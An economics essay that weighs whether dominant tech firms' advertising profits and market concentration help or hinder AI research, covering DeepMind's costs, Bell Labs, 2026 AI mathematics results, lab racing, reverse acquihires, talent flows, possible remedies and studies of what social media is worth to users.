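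### Who paid for the transformer and AlphaFold

A defender can reply that the colleague's auction paid for the research. Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer give one of the clearest accounts of how this happened, although they want a court to break up Google.

According to Ramzanali and Thayer, Google had a dominant search engine by the early 2000s, and its profits paid for data centres. Google hired its first team for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in 2011. By 2012 a team named Google Brain was spending millions of dollars on computing. The head of engineering tried to recruit as many of the field's leading researchers as he could, at a cost of tens of millions. Google quickly recovered some of this money. In 2015 it began using an AI system called RankBrain to order search results, and the system was soon used for 15% of queries.

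In 2017 eight Google staff published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network design in which each word in a passage can draw directly on information from every other word. This lets a computer process the whole passage at once instead of one word after another. Nearly all of today's leading language models, including those of Google's rivals, use this design.

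Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Ramzanali and Thayer give the price as $650 million, and BusinessLive's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) gives it as £400 million, which was about the same amount at the time. DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. It lost another £477 million in 2019, when Google waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan.

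These losses understate what Alphabet spent. DeepMind's revenue of £266 million in 2019 also came from Alphabet, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind is still losing money, but it’s doing great work* reports. Adding it to the loss brings Alphabet's spending for the year to roughly £740 million. About £468 million of that went on staff costs, for a company of around 1,000 people, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*.

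Alphabet's spending produced, among other things, AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's second version came close to experimental accuracy for many proteins. DeepMind later put more than 200 million predicted structures online, and in 2024 two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Anyone can look up a structure for free, so Alphabet doesn't capture most of AlphaFold's social return.

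Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, has said that the company feels no immediate pressure to make hasty decisions about revenue. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, Google's cash gave his scientists the freedom to do research with no obvious product.

But judging by the sums involved, this research probably did not need a monopoly's profits, and any rich and patient funder could have supported it. DeepMind's costs of £740 million were about $950 million, less than three days of Google's 2019 advertising revenue of $134.8 billion. A company a tenth of Google's size could have paid the same amount, though the expense would have been large enough for its shareholders to notice.

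The computing cost even less. The largest model in the transformer paper trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. DeepMind said that training AlphaFold took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks. It trained the program on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive. Scientists, many with government grants, had been adding to that archive since 1971.

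Most of the money went on staff, who were expensive partly because technology companies competed to hire them. DeepMind's leading researchers could command more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted them. Advertising profits therefore funded the research but also helped to make it more expensive. A foundation that tried to hire the same team had to bid against the companies that defenders credit for the research.

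According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree, but it never did. The pledge shows that other patient money existed, though not much of it, since $1 billion would have lasted about a year at the 2019 rate of spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised far more from investors, but mostly after the transformer made a commercial product easier to imagine.

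So the history supports a narrower claim than defenders usually make. Somebody had to pay large salaries for years before there was anything to sell, and Google was one of very few organisations willing to do it. It seems to have been incidental that the money came from advertising.

### The Bell Labs comparison

People who defend Google's research often compare it with Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service for much of the twentieth century. In *Google and Bell Labs*, the economist Arnold Kling published a reader's argument that Google's and AT&T's core businesses made so much money that investors did not ask many questions about side projects.

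The transistor is the standard example. Michael Riordan describes its origins in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, published in Physics Today. The physicist John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface of a semiconductor were keeping electric fields out of it. Bell Labs encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study these electrons as basic research. More than a year later, in November 1947, they made a chance discovery that led to the first transistor. Riordan argues that AT&T could allow such freedom because it had a regulated monopoly.

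Monopoly money had not always had this effect. Bell Labs had plenty of it by 1930 but did not stand out among the best industrial laboratories, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. At RCA, the radio company, David Sarnoff was paying for Vladimir Zworykin's work on television. Karl Jansky of Bell Labs founded radio astronomy by tracing some radio static to interstellar space, but managers barred him from going further because the subject had nothing to do with telephones.

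A monopoly can also delay using its discoveries. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, replied to Riordan that AT&T often delayed introducing Bell Labs' inventions and spaced them out so that each earned an adequate return. Google's experience with the transformer looks a little similar. It published the design in 2017 and was caught off guard in November 2022 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used that design.

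In *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, Gertner (2026) writes, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced, that AT&T's monopoly contributed to the Labs' success, but so did its factories and its network, where engineers could put research to use. He also recalls that the Labs' managers saw no value in the Arpanet, which grew into the internet. He thinks no single organisation can predict technology well enough to control it.

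A commenter on Kling's post argues that patience matters more than size. The commenter cites an estimate, attributed to the computer scientist Alan Kay, that Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed the graphical user interface, laser printing and much else with 25 researchers and about $12 million a year in today's money. The figure is second-hand and Xerox itself dominated the copier market, so the example proves little about monopoly. If the figure is even roughly right, though, steady funding mattered more than the amount.

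The most careful evidence comes from a 1956 antitrust settlement that required AT&T to license all of Bell's existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies. Free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, AT&T still ran the network and bought equipment from its own manufacturer, which probably left outsiders with few customers for their inventions.

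This remedy is more attractive than a tax on advertising for someone who wants to keep long-term corporate research, because it left the laboratory and its funding in place and opened up the results. Google voluntarily did something similar when it published the transformer, but a company can drop a voluntary policy once it becomes inconvenient.

### What AI research produced in 2026

Some defenders consider funding secondary because they think AI research is so valuable that society gains from having very able people do it at almost any lab, whoever owns it and however it earns its money. The results of 2026 make this argument much harder to dismiss than it was a year earlier.

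The most striking examples come from mathematics. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with a smoothly moving fluid reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that this was more progress in his field in a day than in the previous three decades. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified the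 proof within a day using several independent checkers.

Some of these proofs were cheap. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported that OpenAI solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 of computing each. He noted that OpenAI did not give the number of failures. Fortnow put the success rate for the October batch below 10%, which means OpenAI tried more than 3,700 problems to solve 372. If each attempt had also cost $2,000, a solved problem would have cost at least $20,000, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

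The value of a proof is much harder to estimate. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. This matters a great deal to theorists, who had based many other results on that assumption. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm only tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the algorithm won't make anyone's software faster. Pure mathematics has often become useful decades later, and a defender may fairly expect the same here, but nobody can yet put the benefit in dollars.

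The value of AI is easier to measure in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers, against 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The difference, about one cancer per 4,800 women, is small enough to be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced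 breast cancers*.

However, this system, Transpara, was made by the specialist company ScreenPoint Medical, not by one of the big labs (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of regional cancer centres funded the trial. The trial is good evidence that AI can be worth a lot to society, but it is not evidence that society gains when Google or Meta hires the people who might have built the next Transpara.

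Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a better example in support of the large firms. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved up to 85% of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The physicians could not look anything up, which probably made the gap wider than it would be in an ordinary clinic. The test also used written cases, so it did not measure whether the system improves outcomes for patients.

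Weather forecasting is evidence that organizations other than private labs can do this work. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. DeepMind trained it on about four decades of weather records compiled by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that has run its own AI forecasting model since February 2025.

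### Racing labs and costs to outsiders

Total value also overstates a lab's contribution if someone else would have made the same discovery soon afterwards. The lab has then contributed only the time it saved. Suppose a result is worth $12 million a year to society and costs $3 million to find. If a lab finds it ten years before anyone else would have, it adds benefits of $120 million. If a rival was one month away, the lab adds $1 million of benefit for its $3 million, and society is $2 million worse off. The lab gets much the same headlines either way, so this is a form of business stealing in which the lab takes credit from its rival rather than sales.

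The Navier–Stokes proof came out of such a race. OpenAI explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that on 1 September it heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions, and set its newest model to work on the ones still open. The solution came after 88 hours from a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

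OpenAI later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. When the company contacted them, it learned that they had solved a different problem from the one it had been racing to solve. Theirs concerned fluids without viscosity. Before the result came out, someone on OpenAI's side had written to Buckmaster that more details "would be useful to avoid competing". The two announcements came twelve hours apart, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had any influence, though Scientific American notes that the methods were similar.

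OpenAI and Anthropic duplicated each other's work more exactly on the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own soon after, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic says its model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October. If so, all of OpenAI's work on the problem brought the result forward by days or weeks.

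Still, a second attempt is rarely a complete waste. It may succeed if the first fails, and it may go further. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution than OpenAI's in November. In 1998 Charles Jones and John Williams allowed for duplication in research and still estimated that the United States should spend at least two to four times as much on research as it did. Their estimate is an average over the whole economy, though, and a few labs pursuing the same famous problems may do considerably worse.

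Labs also leave some of the work to other people. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Most mathematicians would probably think the results are worth this work.

The risks are more serious. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Claude to find a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes the company as saying that neither affects today's computer systems. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it, which was a clear benefit. But a model that can break a proposed standard may also break one already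 in use. Banks, hospitals and ordinary users would then have to pay for replacements or suffer thefts, and the lab's research budget would not include those costs.

These costs belong in the externality term of the sum and can make it negative. Suppose that each year a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, twice the benefit. Nobody knows the true probability, and a defender can reasonably object that these figures are invented. But racing makes the problem worse whatever the figures are, because a lab that delays a release for more testing bears the full cost of the delay, while most of the added safety goes to other people. OpenAI itself wrote, when it announced its Navier–Stokes proof, that building AI systems people can steer "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of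 progress". Making labs liable for harm would help only partly, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

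## The view that concentration matters more than advertising

Some critics think the real problem is that a few labs recruit from the same small pool of researchers, choose their projects and own the computers they work on. This would still be true if Google and Meta switched from advertising to subscriptions. These critics tend to combine two complaints, that companies now direct research that universities used to leave to the scientists, and that there are so few of these companies. Having more companies might not resolve the first complaint, because a hundred small AI firms could hire away as many researchers from a computer science department as five large ones.

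### Why early research may belong in universities

Economists usually justify university research by arguing that companies do too little research because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, find a use for universities even when they assume that a company can own and sell any idea. Scientists like to choose what they work on, so a university that lets them choose can pay them less than a company that directs them to the most profitable work.

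In the model, a product needs several stages of research and is worth nothing unless all of them succeed. At each stage the scientist studies the idea so far and finds that she would enjoy either the practical next step or some side question that won't lead to the product. At a university she does what she prefers. A company always makes her take the practical step, so her pay has to make up for the risk of disliking it. With one scientist at each stage,

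value in a university = α × p × V − R

value in a company = p × V − R − (1 − α) × z

V is the value of success at this stage, and p is the chance that practical work succeeds. R is what the scientist could earn in another profession, α is the chance that she prefers the practical work, and z is the extra pay she would need for work she was certain to dislike. Subtracting the first line from the second gives (1 − α) × (p × V − z), so the company does better whenever p × V is greater than z.

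Suppose R is $100,000, α is 80% and z is $500,000. The university pays $100,000 and the company pays $200,000. Practical work succeeds 20% of the time, so the university's overall chance of success is 16%. Three stages lead to a product worth $30 million. Success at one stage is worth whatever the next stage is worth, so the calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards.

| Stage | Value of success | Worth in a company | Worth in a university |
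| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (last) | $30 million | $5.8 million | $4.7 million |
| 2 | $5.8 million | $960,000 | $828,000 |
| 1 (first) | $960,000 | −$8,000 | $53,600 |

The company's extra four percentage points cost $100,000 in pay at both the first and last stages, but they are worth $38,400 at the first and $1.2 million at the last. A company would lose money on the first stage and never begin, whereas a university could do that stage and sell the result to a company.

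Pay counts as a social cost here, although it did not in the engineer example. R is what the scientist would have produced in another job, and the premium compensates her for a real loss, which is having to do work she dislikes.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an idea that could lead either to an applied project two stages from a sale or to a more basic one five stages away. The basic project may be worth more if researchers earn university wages but lose money at company wages. A company that owns the idea will then put everyone on the applied project, whether its revenue comes from advertisers or subscribers.

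Aghion and colleagues cite some support for the assumption about pay. In a comparison of job offers made to the same biologists, jobs that allowed more freedom or publication paid less. But scientists' pay is the only cost in the model, and AI research also needs computers. If the first stage in the table needed another $100,000 of computing, the university would lose money on it too. The argument works best for AI research that is cheap to run, such as theory or experiments on small models.

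### Hiring people to keep them from rivals

A dominant company may also hire a researcher to keep her from helping a competitor. Suppose a dominant lab earns $100 million a year from a product. If a start-up hires a certain researcher, it has a 10% chance of launching a rival product, after which each company would earn $30 million a year. The start-up therefore expects to gain $3 million a year from hiring her, while the lab expects to lose $7 million a year if she goes there. The lab will outbid the start-up even if it has no work for her. Customers would have gained from the competition, but they have no part in the bidding.

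This motive weakens as the number of rivals grows. If five labs share the market, each bears only part of the total loss when a newcomer arrives, and each would rather another lab paid to keep the researcher idle.

The motive is stronger when researchers are hard to replace. According to the economics paper *Defensive Hiring*, a 10% rise in pay drew in about 1.7% more researchers between 1970 and 1995, but only 0.7% more between 1996 and 2019. If higher pay attracts almost nobody new, each researcher a large firm hires is one fewer for other employers. In the paper's model, research by incumbent firms discourages new firms, and it slows technological progress if the incumbents are inefficient enough at research.

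The economist Andrea Manera looked for such effects across industries from 1997 to 2012. Sectors that became more concentrated took a disproportionate share of inventors, but later patents cited those inventors' work less often, and growth per inventor slowed. Manera attributes nearly 30% of the decline in the growth of output per worker to inventors working in the wrong sectors. In his model, dominant firms use patents to obstruct their rivals' research, and the best policy for growth is to subsidise newcomers' research in concentrated sectors.

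Manera's data end in 2012, when Google Brain was just getting started, and cover industry in general. Guccione (2026), in *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated*, finds that firms facing strong competition employ the more productive inventors, while less productive ones tend to work in concentrated industries. Some of the poor results in concentrated industries may therefore reflect which inventors work there rather than how firms use them. If so, moving these inventors elsewhere would gain less than Manera's estimate suggests.

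Direct evidence that AI labs keep researchers idle is thin. Some labs reportedly pay scientists to do nothing for a year, known as garden leave, so that they cannot join a rival straight away. Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown University argue that large firms hoard talent in this way, and propose limits on garden leave. But according to Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, which criticises their work, the data show only that one group of software firms kept more skilled staff after the US Supreme Court weakened their patents. A firm that can no longer patent an idea has an ordinary reason to keep the people who understand it.

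A dominant employer can also keep researchers' pay down by hiring too few of them. Lehr estimates that this has slowed growth.

### Taking a start-up's staff without buying the start-up

In an acquihire, a company buys a start-up mainly for its employees. Since 2024, large technology firms have often used reverse acquihires instead. They hire a start-up's founders and best engineers and pay for a licence to its technology or a minority stake, but they don't buy the company, and the rest of it has to continue without the people who left. The US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) described six such deals in a letter to the competition authorities.

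| Date | Firm and start-up | What the firm paid for | Who moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection AI | Access to models, about $650 million | Most of the staff |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Technology licence | Co-founders and other staff |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | Technology licence | Co-founders |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | 49% stake, over $14 billion | Chief executive and other leading staff |
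| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | Technology licence, in a $2.4 billion deal | Chief executive, a co-founder and the research team |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | Technology licence, $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff |

$30 million of the money for Inflection bought a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. NAAG, the association of American states' attorneys general, notes in a legal analysis of such deals that less than a year earlier, investors had put about $1.3 billion into the company at a $4 billion valuation.

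Whether this wasted any talent depends on what Inflection's staff would have done otherwise. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and Inflection, went on to run Microsoft's AI division, which built the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. An independent Inflection might have made something as useful, or it might have run out of money. NAAG accepts that licensing can bring technology to market and that engineers who change jobs can spread new ideas.

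The damage is clearer at Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. Within weeks of Meta's investment, it cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, left because it saw Scale as part of a competitor. Warren and colleagues quote an investor who compared the company to a "gutted fish". Scale's customers could use other suppliers, though, so society lost less than Scale did. The start-up Cognition later bought what remained of Windsurf.

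Competition authorities have mostly watched rather than acted. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two American agencies that review mergers, published a report on AI developers' partnerships with large cloud companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft (FTC, 2025). The two agencies also opened inquiries into the deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said it was beginning to examine whether firms used such deals to avoid merger review. LexisNexis reported that no regulator had undone one by then. A month later the law firm Mintz wrote in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) that it was unclear whether closer scrutiny would lead to enforcement.

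Nvidia may not have been deterred. In October 2026 it was in early talks to buy Reflection AI or increase its $800 million stake (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*). The Financial Times, which broke the story, noted that hiring Reflection's staff could avoid a lengthy review. Large firms also still buy startups outright. In November Meta bought Conductor, whose app runs several AI coding agents at once, for its Superintelligence Labs (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*).

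### Secret results and scarce computers

An employer that keeps its research secret also hides which of its researchers are good. When a computer scientist publishes an important result, other employers can see it and offer her a job where she would be worth more, but only her present employer knows about an unpublished result, and it has little reason to tell anyone. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, studies this problem among computer scientists with doctorates and argues that employers' private information can leave people in the wrong firms. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that researchers publish less after moving to industry.

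It is less clear that concentration causes the secrecy. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, observe that most AI labs shared their findings about model designs quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Fierce competition then ended this openness. Google published the transformer when it had little reason to fear a rival. A break-up that created more rivals could therefore make labs more secretive.

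Computing power is a better example of what outsiders lack. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer employers with enough of it to train the most advanced models, and that researchers also benefit from working together. A new lab therefore has to pay people extra to leave an established one. Universities face the same problem with less money, and the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

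Outsiders also lack the labs' newest models. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that these are months ahead of anything the public can use. They cite an OpenAI estimate that its median researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If that is right, a researcher who leaves for a university gives up valuable research tools as well as salary.

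### Who is left to check the labs

Chandar and Frazier, of Stanford and the University of Texas, call this concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower". They worry that as professors and students leave for the labs, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A legislator who wants to know whether a safety test is meaningful needs advice from someone who understands the test and doesn't work for the company that ran it. The public benefit of that advice is an externality, so salary offers don't reflect it.

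A hundred labs could hire as many experts away from universities as a few labs could, but the loss is worse when there are only a few. If there are five labs rather than a hundred, an expert who falls out with one loses a large share of the possible jobs, grants and access to models, and so may hesitate to criticise them.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, also want universities to provide independent criticism and research driven by curiosity instead of profit. They are most concerned about pay. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Sanders and Schneier cite a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, but it suggests that universities are losing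 the people they most want to keep.

They think such offers rest on the myth of the "10x engineer" who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. Papers by larger teams have more impact, and the average size of Nobel laureates' teams has steadily grown. They conclude that money does more good when spent on building strong institutions than on a few stars.

The evidence on teams doesn't quite establish this. A leader's ability may matter more in a large team, as Murphy and colleagues argued about entrepreneurs. Google DeepMind, one of Sanders and Schneier's own examples of a strong institution, paid its leading researchers more than $1 million a year. That pay is only a transfer, like the engineer's salary in the earlier example.

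Their proposals are for universities and public-interest labs. They want higher pay for graduate students and junior researchers, and slower growth in pay for prominent professors. They also want universities to promote people for advising governments and maintaining free software, and to protect researchers from corporate and political interference. They suggest that public labs follow the example of Apertus, a language model from two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers released the data and development process as well as the code and model, and did not try to match the most advanced labs.

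Intellectual freedom can make up for only a limited difference in pay. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry jobs that allowed publication could pay about 20% less than those that prohibited it. For someone earning $300,000, the freedom to publish is then worth $60,000 a year. That might keep many good researchers in universities, but it will not match an offer of $62.5 million a year.

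### If the money runs out

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks a collapse in AI investment could make the industry even more concentrated (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026). He warns that dominant firms could absorb their weaker rivals unless regulators act first, and he compares the situation to the railways. After the panic of 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt American lines into a few large systems.

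In a bust, the labs most at risk would be those that need new money from investors. Alphabet could cover its costs from the profits of Search and YouTube if it built fewer data centres. A bust could therefore move researchers from labs that charge their customers to labs that depend on advertising. Even someone who cares only about concentration has some reason to care where a lab's money comes from.

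### The case for a few large labs

Having few labs may also be the cheapest way to build advanced models. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving an extra customer costs little, and the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that such spending has roughly tripled each year. At that pace, the final training run of a leading model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Ten labs that each trained one would spend $38 billion, while two would spend $7.6 billion, leaving about $30 billion of chips, electricity and labour for other uses.

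Rising training costs may also reduce the number of labs. Suppose customers pay $24 billion a year above the cost of serving them, and each lab must spend $4 billion a year on training. Six labs can cover their costs. If training costs then triple and the $24 billion only doubles, four can. Korinek and Vipra see a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. They add that a lab with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, which could prevent rivals from catching up. But the market is growing too, and they do not know whether it will grow faster than training costs.

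So far the labs have competed hard. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4, released 20 months earlier. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices at the leading labs barely covered the cost of running the models. New companies still appear. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, who co-created MapReduce and was until recently Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up science with AI (AIAIAI.FYI, *Startups*). That equals about three days of Meta's capital spending, so it is unclear whether such a company can train the most advanced models.

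This is a good reply to the claim that one firm already controls AI, but a weaker one to the claim that research lacks variety, because the labs may compete fiercely and still all try the same ideas. Although economies of scale make it cheaper for one lab to train a given model for everyone, they give it no advantage over five labs in deciding which ideas to try.

More competition isn't always better either, because it may lead labs to skimp on testing. In October 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from competition law so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration responded that the companies were digging a moat around their own businesses, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an agreement could both make AI safer and entrench the companies that signed it.

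### What the remedies would cost

Public computing is the easiest remedy to price. In 2023 an American federal task force estimated that the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to computers, data and models, would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Korinek and Vipra suggest that this kind of funding could make it easier for researchers to stay in universities. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend as much as the estimate on property and equipment in about two days. The money would pay for many modest experiments, but it would not cover one final training run at the $3.8 billion suggested by Korinek and Vipra's figures.

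Stricter merger control needs little public money. American law requires companies to report mergers above $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The FTC commissioner Mark Meador has said the agency can examine a hiring deal even if nobody reported it. NAAG argues that existing law can cover some of these deals because it forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so courts can consider rivals that have hardly begun to sell anything. In 2023 an appeals court accepted a market made up largely of cancer tests still in development.

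Regulators take a risk when they wait to challenge an acquisition. The FTC sued over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years afterwards and lost, partly because the market had changed so much by then. But a regulator that acts early has to guess whether the start-up would have become a serious competitor.

Start-ups and their investors would bear much of the cost of stricter rules. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that has a 10% chance of being worth $80 million and a 30% chance of ending in a $10 million deal for its staff. The expected return is $11 million, so the investment is worth making. If regulators block the staff deal, the expected return falls to $8 million and the investor won't fund the company. A rule aimed only at the largest buyers would do less harm, since smaller firms could still bid for the staff.

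The cost of a public-interest lab depends on what it is meant to do. DeepMind cost about $950 million to run in 2019, with around 1,000 people, and researchers' pay has risen since. Trying to match the leading models would also require several billion dollars a year for computing, which is presumably why the developers of Apertus attempted something smaller. Raising the stipends of 10,000 doctoral students by $20,000 each, which is closer to what Sanders and Schneier want, would cost $200 million a year.

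A new public lab would also need researchers. If their supply responds to pay as weakly as *Defensive Hiring* estimates, much of any new hiring budget would go into higher salaries for existing researchers. The lab would then take most of its staff from companies and universities, which would lose the work those people had been doing. Public computing avoids part of this problem because it makes researchers who have stayed in universities more productive without anyone having to bid for them.

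## Whether social media and online advertising leave people better off

Critics and defenders of advertising-funded platforms disagree about whether users gain anything from them. Economists have tested this mostly by removing a person's own account, everyone's accounts at once, or just the advertisements, and the answer depends heavily on which of these they remove.

### What people want in return for giving up a platform

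Because Facebook is free, economists estimate its value to users by offering them money to stop using it. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 Facebook users in thirteen countries in spring 2022 whether they would stay off Facebook for a month in return for a payment. Each user saw one amount, picked at random from nine between $5 and $100. The researchers later made the offer for real to some of those who had said yes, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The median valuation, the amount that half of users would refuse, was about $31 a month across the thirteen countries and $49 in the United States. Estimates from three earlier American studies were $48, $64 and $100.

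Facebook's revenue at the time was about $16 a month per user in the United States and Canada. If these figures are right, a typical American user got about three times as much value from Facebook as the company got in revenue from that user.

The consumer surplus is large partly because the price is zero, so the user keeps the full $49. The wording of the question also matters, because income limits what people can pay for something but not what they can demand for giving it up. This may help explain why Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018) reports so high a value for search engines, which the typical American would not give up for less than $17,500 a year. In the same study, the figure for social media was about $300. Even if the search figure shouldn't be taken literally, the gap suggests that Google's main advertising-funded product is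 worth far more to its users than Meta's.

Stated valuations are also somewhat unreliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emailed a real offer to 381 people who had said yes in the survey. Only 170 accepted, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the whole month. Some of the emails probably went to spam folders, but some users may have realized they valued Facebook more than they had thought, in which case the estimates are too low.

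A deeper problem is that everyone in these studies answers assuming that everybody else will stay on the platform, which would make the estimates too high.

### Why a student might pay for everyone to quit

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which the American Economic Review published in December 2025. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under three conditions.

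The 371 TikTok users in the final sample wanted an average of $55 to quit alone, but only $39 if the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to quit for money, since the app is worth less with fewer people on it. On average, they would have paid $24 for all participating students, including themselves, to quit together. The 235 Instagram users wanted $47 to quit alone and $37 if others were quitting too, and would have paid $6 for everyone to quit.

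These answers are consistent, although they look contradictory. If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, the averages imply the following values for a student over four weeks.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have quit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| The student has quit | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is −$24 minus $55. A student who is at −$24 and demands $55 to quit alone must expect quitting to leave her at −$79. She would be worse off because she would miss what her friends are sharing and talking about.

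This student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if they use it and by $39 if they don't. Students like her therefore all use it, and each ends up $24 worse off than if none of them did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An informal pact to quit would probably fail, because each student would gain by quietly going back.

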